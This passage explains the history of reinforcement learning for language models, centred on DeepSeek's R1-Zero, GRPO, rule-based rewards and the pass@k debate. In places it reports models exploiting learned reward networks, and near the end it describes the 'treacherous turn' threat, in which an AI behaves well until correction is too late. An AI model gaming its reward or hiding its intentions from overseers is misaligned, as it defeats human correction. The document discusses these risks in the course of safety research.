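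GRPO also has a KL penalty and PPO's clipping, but DeepSeek kept both weak. For R1, it set the clipping limit so that a probability could grow elevenfold in one round of updates, whereas a common limit is 20% growth. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the team replaced the frozen reference model with the current one. The result is close to REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline, a method Google's translation team had used in 2016 with 15 samples per sentence.

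GRPO, the simpler method, also did considerably better than PPO on a set of mathematics problems when PPO used its usual setting of λ = 0.95. This setting controls how much PPO relies on its predictions of future reward. PPO nearly caught up at λ = 1, where it uses the actual final reward minus a learned baseline. DeepSeek's explanation was that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer when the model may go on to revise it.

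### Rewards from rules

In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward came from a trained network. *DeepSeek-R1* used only rules to reward reasoning tasks, because its team had found that models learn to exploit reward networks during long training. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a box. For coding problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, separate from the answer.

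The reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

These rewards are more reliable than BLEU but not perfect. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a random guess on a science question with four to eight options is right 12.5% to 25% of the time. Good checkers also take work to build. For 7,655 competition programming problems without public test cases, the team had a language model write programs that generated candidate tests. The team then discarded tests that correct solutions failed and selected ones that exposed faulty solutions.

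### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek skipped the usual next stage, training on written examples of good answers, because it suspected that human examples would limit exploration, and because written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that help to solve a problem.

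In each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common of several answers was used. (The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 71.0% for R1-Zero.) On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the model soon reached 90–95% on the easier levels. Its accuracy on the hardest level took longer to improve, rising from about 55% to 90%.

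The answers also grew longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words associated with second thoughts, such as "mistake", "check" and "wait", became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. In one answer, the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

DeepSeek presented this as spontaneous development, but it had raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, and the change may also have contributed to the surge in "wait". Longer answers would in any case contain more of these words.

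Nor had the base model started without examples of reasoning. Its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said that it had not added such answers deliberately. As a check, it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from another developer that came out before o1. After about 10,000 steps, this model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. Exposure to o1's style of reasoning was therefore not necessary for a large gain. (Whether such training adds abilities that the base model lacks is a separate dispute.)

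The test problems might also have leaked into the pretraining data, which extended to July 2024. The team removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but admitted that this filter would miss paraphrases. The final R1 model solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, held after its training, so memorisation cannot explain most of its performance.

### Smaller base models

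DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, without becoming more accurate. Training succeeded with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek recommended that other researchers use large models.

Other teams soon got better results with small models. The table gives 2024 AIME scores after reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

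| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 47.0% |
| MiMo-7B | 7 | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 | 43.3% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 | 22.3% |

MiMo-7B, from the electronics company Xiaomi, scored higher than a Qwen model more than four times its size. A base model's suitability therefore depends on more than its number of parameters, and the pretraining data probably matter a great deal. The comparison is rough, because the teams used different training questions and methods. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when Shao and colleagues rewarded it at random.

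Imitation still worked better for small models when they had a strong teacher. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. The resulting model scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for the same base model after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had similarly found that training on good references beat training on a reward in translation.

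Adding reinforcement learning after imitation did not reliably help either. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained first on R1's answers and then with reinforcement learning. Only one, DeepScaleR, improved significantly across the tests. The developers of another had reported gains of 10–15%, which disappeared in the retest. Two more did better on the 2024 AIME, but the gains largely did not carry over to the 2025 exam.

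### Ten years after MIXER

MIXER (Ranzato and colleagues' method) and R1-Zero both trained a model on an automatic score for its own complete outputs, but they differed in almost every other way.

| | MIXER (2015) | R1-Zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Word sequences shared with a human reference | Correct final answer, plus required format |
| Starting model | Recurrent network with 128 to 512 units, trained on about 80,000 to 180,000 examples of one task | 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of general text |
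| Output | Usually a sentence of 10 to 30 words | Hundreds to thousands of tokens |
| Samples per prompt | 1 | 16 |
| Baseline | Linear regression | Average reward of the group |
| Gain | 1.4 to 3.2 points of BLEU or ROUGE-2 | 62 points of accuracy on AIME |

The gains are on different scales, so the last row does not mean that R1-Zero improved twenty times as much. A perfectly good translation can score far below 100 on BLEU, whereas a model can score 100% on AIME. But R1-Zero's rise from one AIME problem in six to more than three in four is unmistakable, unlike Google's BLEU gain in 2016.

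Answer keys also differed from the data used in machine translation, where any team that could calculate BLEU already had a human translation to imitate. An answer key might give the number 12 without the pages of work that lead to it. Maximum-likelihood training on the key could teach a model to write "12" immediately, which is of little use for a hard problem. Reinforcement learning can use the key to reward any reasoning that reaches the answer.

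This was possible because the base model succeeded fairly often from the start. Its initial success rate was 15.6%, so by the earlier formula, (1 − p)/p, the signal equals the noise at between five and six samples. If every training question were that hard, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one right answer. The small task-specific networks of 2015 would almost never have solved such a problem, so nearly all of their groups would have produced no update.

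In mathematics, a model can gain a lot by learning to use longer outputs, because they leave room to test an idea, find a mistake and start again, whereas extra words in a translation are usually errors. The added length should still have made training harder, because a single reward now had to cover thousands of tokens instead of 20. Taking 16 samples per prompt was hardly new, since Google had already taken 15.

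### The present scale

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $202,000, and at $294,000 for R1 as a whole, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding the base model and earlier experiments. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, R1-Zero would have trained on about 210 billion of its own tokens, or 1.4% of the number used in pretraining, though each took more computation because the model had to generate it first. The share had been similarly small for InstructGPT. The breakthrough of 2025 therefore did not depend on spending most of the training budget on reinforcement learning, though o1's scores had risen with more of it, which gave developers a reason to spend more.

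By the end of 2025, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards was standard practice. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook updated in November 2026 (Lambert, 2026), lists it as one of three main methods for turning a pretrained model into a useful one, along with training on written examples and on human preferences.

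The range of tasks has also widened since R1. R1 could not use search engines or calculators, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the standard chat model built on the same base. In Lambert's book, the sequence of standard training recipes continues from R1 to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The book also covers reasoning with software tools.

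### Where answers cannot be checked

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. To make R1, DeepSeek brought back the methods it had left out of R1-Zero. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then went back to the base model, trained it on the 800,000 examples, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined rules with reward models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but its AlpacaEval score rose to 87.6%.

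DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. It had the same weakness as OpenAI's reward models. When DeepSeek trained the language model against it for too long, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

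DeepSeek said it could not build a dependable reward for writing. A language model can compare an answer with a known correct one, but DeepSeek found that this worked best when the correct answer was a phrase or a single sentence. Lambert describes another approach, in which a model grades each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. The adversarial rewards of 2025 and 2026 are a third approach. All three again rely on a trained network's judgement, which the model in training may learn to exploit.

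## Which technical change mattered most

Between MIXER in 2015 and R1-Zero in 2025, developers gained better starting models, algorithms and rewards, along with more computing power and better software. The table compares the main cases. Computing effort covers only the reinforcement learning stage, and its units vary with the available evidence.

| Case | Starting model | Reward | Algorithm | Computing effort | Result |
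|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIXER, 2015 | Recurrent network, 128 to 512 units | BLEU or ROUGE-2 | REINFORCE | One sample per input | Reward up 1.4 to 3.2 points |
| SeqGAN, 2016 | Recurrent network | Discriminator | REINFORCE | N completions per token | No better than an ordinary model at a lower temperature |
| Google translation, 2016 | Recurrent network, 16 layers | GLEU | Policy gradient, 15 samples | About 3 days | French BLEU up about 1 point, human ratings flat |
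| Salesforce summaries, 2017 | Recurrent network | ROUGE-L | Self-critical training | Two summaries per article | Higher ROUGE, less readable text |
| GPT-2 fine-tuning, 2019 | 774 million parameters | Reward model | PPO | About 2 million texts | Learned styles, but copied its summaries |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 6.7 billion parameters | Reward model | PPO | 320 GPU-days | Preferred to human summaries about 65% of the time |
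| InstructGPT, 2022 | 175 billion parameters | Reward model | PPO | 60 petaflop/s-days | Preferred to the imitation model 73% of the time |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | 671 billion parameters | Checked answers | GRPO | About 4,200 GPU-days | AIME accuracy up from 15.6% to 77.9% |

Nearly every column changes over the decade, so the table can't show which change was responsible. Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more informative, and they mostly suggest that the starting model made the biggest difference.

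### Better starting models

Shunyu Yao's 2025 essay *The Second Half* divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment and priors, meaning what the agent knows before training. Yao argues that for decades researchers concentrated on algorithms and started almost every experiment from scratch. OpenAI then built game and web environments, but its agents never came close to using a computer competently. According to Yao, researchers learned only after GPT-2 or GPT-3 that "the missing piece is priors".

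Yao's experience shows that pretraining alone was not enough. In 2019, Yao trained an agent based on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new ones. Yao concluded that internet text prepares a model better for conversation than for games, and that the agent also needed to reason in words before acting.

In classical theory, adding thoughts to the list of possible actions should make learning harder. Suppose one of two boxes contains $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding endless empty boxes reduces that to nothing. Yao argues that a pretrained model avoids this problem because it is already more likely to produce useful thoughts. This explanation fits R1-Zero well, but it fits OpenAI's 2020 summarization models less well because they succeeded without writing out any reasoning.

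*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) applied the same algorithms to two base models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, using the same human preference data on conversations. With the best algorithm, Llama's answers beat the reference answers 64.1% of the time and Pythia's 43.7%. However, the two runs used different batch sizes and reward models, and some of the gap probably existed before reinforcement learning.

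Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Select and Improve*, keeping the same base model and changing only what it learned just before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic puzzles with numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. Half the puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions that went only forwards, a second on solutions that went only backwards, and a third on an even mix of the two.

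All three copies then solved about 80% of puzzles with two to five steps. After the same reinforcement learning on puzzles with six to nine steps, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%. The mixed model reached at least 95%, because it learned to pick the right method for each puzzle. Since all three had started with the same accuracy, the difference came from the range of methods they had learned. No model developed a new method.

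In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems, and varied how often one type of story appeared. Half of the problems in the later reinforcement learning used that story type. When it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed on it. When it made up 1%, all in two-operation problems, reinforcement learning worked even on problems with 20 operations.

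The reason is the shortage of successful samples described earlier. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, looked for phrases that mark the points where a model goes wrong. For a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, one such phrase was "Let's recheck", and only 5.6% of the answers containing it were correct. The model had seen the phrase often in pretraining but had not learned what to do after writing it. Reinforcement learning did not reduce how often the model reached such points, and the model produced few successful continuations to learn from.

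Wang and Chen then collected 35 million tokens of pretraining text containing these phrases, trained the base model on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This text worked better than an equal amount of comparison text in 10 of 11 settings. The largest gains were only about two points. Most settings had a single run, though repeated runs differed by about one point.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

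If the starting model matters this much, reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They usually sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

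where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

A model that solves each problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@128 of 92%. A model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 80% on both. The second model is far more useful, but the first can solve more problems given enough attempts.

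*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
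|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better on the first attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. In a related test on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both helps and limits reinforcement learning. It makes good answers common enough to reinforce, but outputs unlike those the pretrained model normally produces are usually nonsense, so training discourages them. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range.

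Some of the narrowing in the table may be overfitting. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the 2,000 problems. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@k counts lucky answers. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was none on a test with many physics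 problems.

A reward for the final answer can also improve the reasoning that leads to it. For example, if sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time, and 30% of the samples are sound, then a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages 0.41. Relative to this baseline, sound reasoning earns +0.49 on average and flawed reasoning −0.21, so training favours sound reasoning even though only the answer is checked.

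Lucky guesses can't account for all of the original result. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will rarely pass every test. They also read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge. Wen and colleagues used a reasoning model as the judge, which might have favoured answers written in a style similar to its own, although they checked some of its verdicts by hand.

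Both sides may be right about different problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained their models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on such problems but not pass@128. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42 points. Training on problems far too hard for the model did not produce this gain.

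Other studies find that models learn to combine skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than in training and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems made of two linked parts reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on ordinary problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would call this improving a known method, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as new.

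Longer training might extend the range further, but it has its own difficulties. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the model suddenly got worse at programming during one extended run. The team had to replace the reference model for the KL penalty and reset the optimiser before training could continue.

Most users benefit from a more reliable model even if it has no new abilities, because they usually can't pick out the one correct answer among 256.

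### Better algorithms

PPO dates from 2017, and OpenAI used it in all its language projects from 2019 to 2022, so the timing fits. Many researchers also assumed it was better than the alternatives. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) compared training methods on seven language tasks but left out REINFORCE because earlier work had found PPO strictly better in other fields.

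Ahmadian and colleagues tested that assumption on text, using one set of human preferences about summaries and another about conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred each model's output to a reference text.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, four samples per prompt (RLOO) | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
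| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average of the other samples' rewards from each reward. For k samples, this equals k/(k − 1) times the difference between the reward and the whole group's average. The winning baseline was therefore the same as the one Google had used for translation in 2016, apart from a constant factor.

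These results do not prove that PPO is always worse. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. But PPO's safeguards clearly added little. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off slightly improved the reward. Performance also fell steadily as the team made PPO rely more on predicted rewards, which reduce variance at the cost of bias.

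Ahmadian and colleagues argue that REINFORCE's gradients are less noisy for language models because training starts from a strong model. The method's reputation for noisy gradients came from experiments with randomly initialized or weak networks. After imitation training, their Llama model gave about 60% of the probability at each step to a single token and over 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Its samples therefore vary less, which makes the updates vary less too.

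A short calculation suggests that this is only part of the reason. For one sampled token with a fixed reward of 1, the total variance of the update to the logits is

1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. For 32,000 equally likely tokens, this is almost exactly 1. With 60% on one token and 2% on each of 15 others, it is about 0.63, so the concentration removes only about a third of the noise. A strong model also succeeds much more often, and in the earlier two-option example the number of samples needed grew as 1/p. That effect can be many thousands of times larger.

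Choshen and colleagues had seen concentrated probability as an obstacle to exploration, but long answers leave more room for variety. If a model picks its most likely token 60% of the time, the chance of picking it 60 times in a row is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Long samples will therefore almost always differ, and a pretrained model's alternatives are often sensible.

Yue and colleagues ran the best test of algorithms with checkable rewards, training the same Qwen model on the same problems with six of them. Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 34.5% to between 73.5% and 75.6%. ReMax, which uses the self-critical baseline from 2016, scored lowest, and DAPO, which needed three to six times as many samples per batch, scored highest. The gain was 39.0 points with ReMax and 41.1 with DAPO, so a shortage of good algorithms is a poor explanation for the delay.

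### Better rewards

The 2017 summaries are the best evidence for this explanation, because the algorithm raised their ROUGE scores while making the text much worse. But even crude rewards can help a pretrained model. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained small pretrained models, with 117 or 220 million parameters, on a range of rewards, many based on word overlap. By automatic scores, reinforcement learning after supervised training beat supervised training alone on six of the seven tasks. Human judges confirmed the advantage on three of the five tasks they assessed.

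On three tasks, including writing a sentence from a list of given words, these models still needed supervised training before reinforcement learning worked well. Without that training, the KL penalty kept the model close to an original that could not do the task, and on two of the tasks the model learned to repeat parts of its input. Removing the penalty was not a solution because it could make the text less natural. This happened in a task that rewarded positive film reviews, although the positivity score rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

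Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the reward on the sentence-writing task. They trained one version on METEOR, a word-matching score, and the other on a reward model learned from human judgements of 417 pairs of sentences. People preferred the second version's sentences in 682 comparisons and the first version's in 587, so they favoured the learned reward only 54% of the time. This reward model was only moderately accurate, so more judgements might have widened the gap.

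Learned rewards made a larger difference in harder tasks with more careful labelling, as OpenAI's work on summaries showed. Checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, but they were not new. In 2015 a program could already mark a sum or run a software test, but no model could pass even occasionally. A good reward was necessary, but it became useful for difficult tasks only after the starting models had improved.

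### Computing power and software

Poor software probably discouraged many researchers. Ramamurthy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a lack of open-source tools was seriously slowing progress, and they released their own library. They also found that small details could make training fail. Training often diverged with dropout switched on, and translation models got high rewards in training but low test scores if the sampling method differed between the two. PPO was also awkward to run because it can require four models in memory at once. But Google had its own software and had already turned off dropout in 2016, so these problems do not explain its flat human ratings.

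Computing power seems at first a much stronger explanation. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 chip-hours. Each of DeepSeek's chips is rated at more than a hundred times the speed of one of the 96 GPUs that Google used in 2016, so the same training would have taken all 96 over a decade. At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, training on the older GPUs would have cost about $10 million, compared with $202,000 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek paid about 4 cents per sampled answer, including the training on it.

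Researchers in 2016 did not need such long samples, however. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. A 20-token translation from a network with 250 million parameters, roughly the size of Google's, therefore takes about 10¹⁰ operations. A 10,000-token answer from R1-Zero, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, takes about 7 × 10¹⁴. That is some 70,000 times as many, so even on much faster chips, one sample now takes hundreds of times more chip time than in 2016. Google drew 15 samples per sentence and still saw little benefit.

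Google's hardware could in principle even have handled the reinforcement learning in a small modern experiment. In the first 150 steps of Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, which raised MATH-500 accuracy from 34.5% to 74.4%, the model generated at most 1.3 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six more, so the total for a model with 7 billion parameters is about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. If each of Google's GPUs had reached 20% of a peak speed of 9 trillion operations per second, they would have finished in about five days. Limited memory would have made the run take longer, perhaps several times as long.

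More computing power mattered mainly because it made it possible to pretrain the starting model. Pretraining a network of that size on 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used, takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. At the same speed, Google's 96 GPUs would have taken more than a century.

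## Research communities, motives and resources

Reinforcement learning brought little benefit before 2019 because the starting models were weak. Some researchers kept working on it while others turned to something else, partly because their communities had different goals and resources.

### Counting the papers

Reinforcement learning was a popular subject overall. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted the topics of 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. The number of papers on reinforcement learning rose every year, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew almost as fast, so reinforcement learning's share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. These figures cover every use of the method, including games and robots. They may miss some work on text, because language researchers tend to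 label their papers by task and machine learning researchers by method.

Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) collected preprints from June 2017 to December 2018, adjusted their citation counts for age, and labelled by hand the 100 leading papers in machine learning and the 100 in language processing. Reinforcement learning was one of the two most important methods on the machine learning list. Only 5% of the language papers mentioned it in their abstracts, although most of the prominent language tasks involved generating text. Eger and colleagues left open whether language research would catch up or whether the method suited language less well.

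The 5% share reflects a small but active interest. In 2018 the field's main conference, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, offered a tutorial called *Deep Reinforcement Learning for NLP* (Wang, Li and He, 2018). It covered text generation, dialogue and extracting facts from text, and discussed when the methods fail. One of the presenters, Jiwei Li, had led the 2016 study of hand-written rewards for conversation.

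In *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021), Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues still described deep reinforcement learning for language as "in its infancy" compared with supervised learning, which they found surprising given reinforcement learning's success in board games. Dialogue was the most studied use, while translation and text generation were not widely known applications. They suggested that the states, actions and rewards are hard to define in some language tasks. That difficulty cannot explain much of the neglect in text generation, because Ranzato and colleagues had defined all three there in 2015.

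Two surveys give yearly counts for narrower topics. *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) covers 35 papers, some of which avoid reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) covers methods that work with little training data. A dash means the survey lists no papers for that year.

| Year | Adversarial text generation | Data-efficient reinforcement learning for language models |
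|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | – |
| 2017 | 7 | – |
| 2018 | 10 | 1 |
| 2019 | 11 | – |
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | – | 2 |
| 2022 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | – | 2 |
| 2024 | – | 8 |
| 2025 | – | 109 |

The adversarial papers declined after Caccia and colleagues, among others, showed how little the method added. The survey required each paper to have at least one citation, which may also have excluded some recent ones. The jump in the last column came in the year DeepSeek published R1. But that survey lists nothing from 2015 to 2017, when several teams were already training text generators with rewards. It makes the subject look newer than it was because it covers work on large language models, and the earlier teams had trained translators, summarisers and chatbots.

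General-purpose language models were a small research subject for most of this period. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Natural Language Processing Research* (2023), publications on language models grew strongly only from 2018. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords until 2022, and 3,720 in 2025.

Research on rewards for text was therefore not neglected before 2019. Reinforcement learning came closer to being neglected in deployed systems, although Google had tested it on a production system under development and had reasons to leave it out. Hardly anyone had tried it on large general-purpose language models because very few existed.

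### Language researchers and the score to beat

About half of the leading language papers that Eger and colleagues labelled presented a system that beat the previous best result. In translation and summarisation, that usually meant a higher BLEU or ROUGE score. Reinforcement learning suited this competition because it could maximise the score directly.

The same competition gave researchers little reason to collect human judgements, which cost money and could lead to a lower score. On a leaderboard ranked by ROUGE, the summaries that Böhm and colleagues improved with human ratings would have looked worse. A team that only wanted a higher BLEU score also had easier methods, such as better beam search or more training data.

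Some language researchers did work towards better rewards. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how they replaced word-matching scores with learned ones, then used those as rewards to train text generators. For example, researchers introduced BLEURT in 2020, tested it in a competition for translation metrics, and tried it as a reward in 2021. BLEURT learns from human ratings, so this work came close to OpenAI's reward models, though it started from evaluation metrics.

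Research on evaluation metrics and research on reward models had little contact. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Papers on reward models mostly cited work from machine learning conferences rather than language conferences. The sample begins too late to show how separate the communities were in 2018, but it suggests that many researchers who later took up reward models did not build on the earlier work on judging text.

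### Games and learning from scratch

Reinforcement learning specialists had good reasons to prefer games to text. A game produces a score automatically, and an agent can play it as often as computing power allows, whereas judging text requires a human reader or an unreliable formula. In April 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms on a shared set of tasks. These included simulated robots, board games and Atari games, but the text tasks were only toy problems.

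That December, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a more ambitious platform. It let an agent use games, websites and other programs as a person would, by looking at the pixels on a screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Jack Clark of OpenAI explained the thinking behind it in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, writing that AI's new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets" (Clark, 2016). But OpenAI's later success with language depended on a static dataset, a collection of web pages.

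In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy called the years spent on games "a misstep". He worked at OpenAI during those years, where he doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and worked within the Universe project on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse. Yao blames the failure of such agents on their lack of prior knowledge.

The focus on games later helped language models. PPO came out of research on games and simulated robots, and OpenAI worked out how to learn from human comparisons on the same kinds of task. But these tasks also encouraged researchers to assume that a problem has a clear optimum, which did not fit text. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that reinforcement learning's best-known successes before ChatGPT were in games and control problems, such as running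 a fusion reactor. Designers of these systems can usually state exactly what counts as success. Human preferences change over time and differ between people, so a model of them has no such optimum.

### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research, argued that machines should learn mainly by predicting the world. In a keynote called *Predictive Learning*, at a leading machine learning conference in December 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, was the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

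The comparison was about how much information each method gives the machine. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), a set of slides from the following month, gave figures for each. Predicting missing parts of a video supplies millions of unreliable bits per sample, human labels supply 10 to 10,000 bits, and a reward supplies "a few bits for some samples". By October 2019, LeCun (2019) was calling the bulk of the cake self-supervised learning, and reinforcement learning was still the cherry.

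R1-Zero's results show that these proportions were about right. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so the model's 5.3 million training answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 700 kilobytes. The model had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Yet its accuracy on AIME rose by 62 points. A few bits can improve a model greatly if it already knows a lot, because it only has to learn which of its existing methods to use more often.

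In his slides, LeCun described the cake as "not a jab at RL" and mentioned that Facebook's laboratory had won a 2016 competition at the video game Doom. Facebook had already produced MIXER, and its negotiation agents followed a few months later. LeCun also proposed that part of an AI system's goal should be trainable, so that it could learn what its human trainers value, which is close to the idea of a reward model.

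But according to the slides, reinforcement learning without a model of the world also worked in games and "doesn't really work in the real world". Such views may have steered money and people towards pretraining. If so, they probably helped reinforcement learning more than they hurt it in the long run, since pretraining later made it effective for language models.

### The safety motive

Christiano worked on human feedback for a different reason. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled believing since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to have people evaluate the systems' actions and train the systems to act in ways people rated highly.

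Christiano also expected this approach to run into problems, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of an advanced system's actions. Such a system might also behave well until it was too late to correct it, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Christiano wanted to work on remedies such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge harder questions. Irving favoured debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

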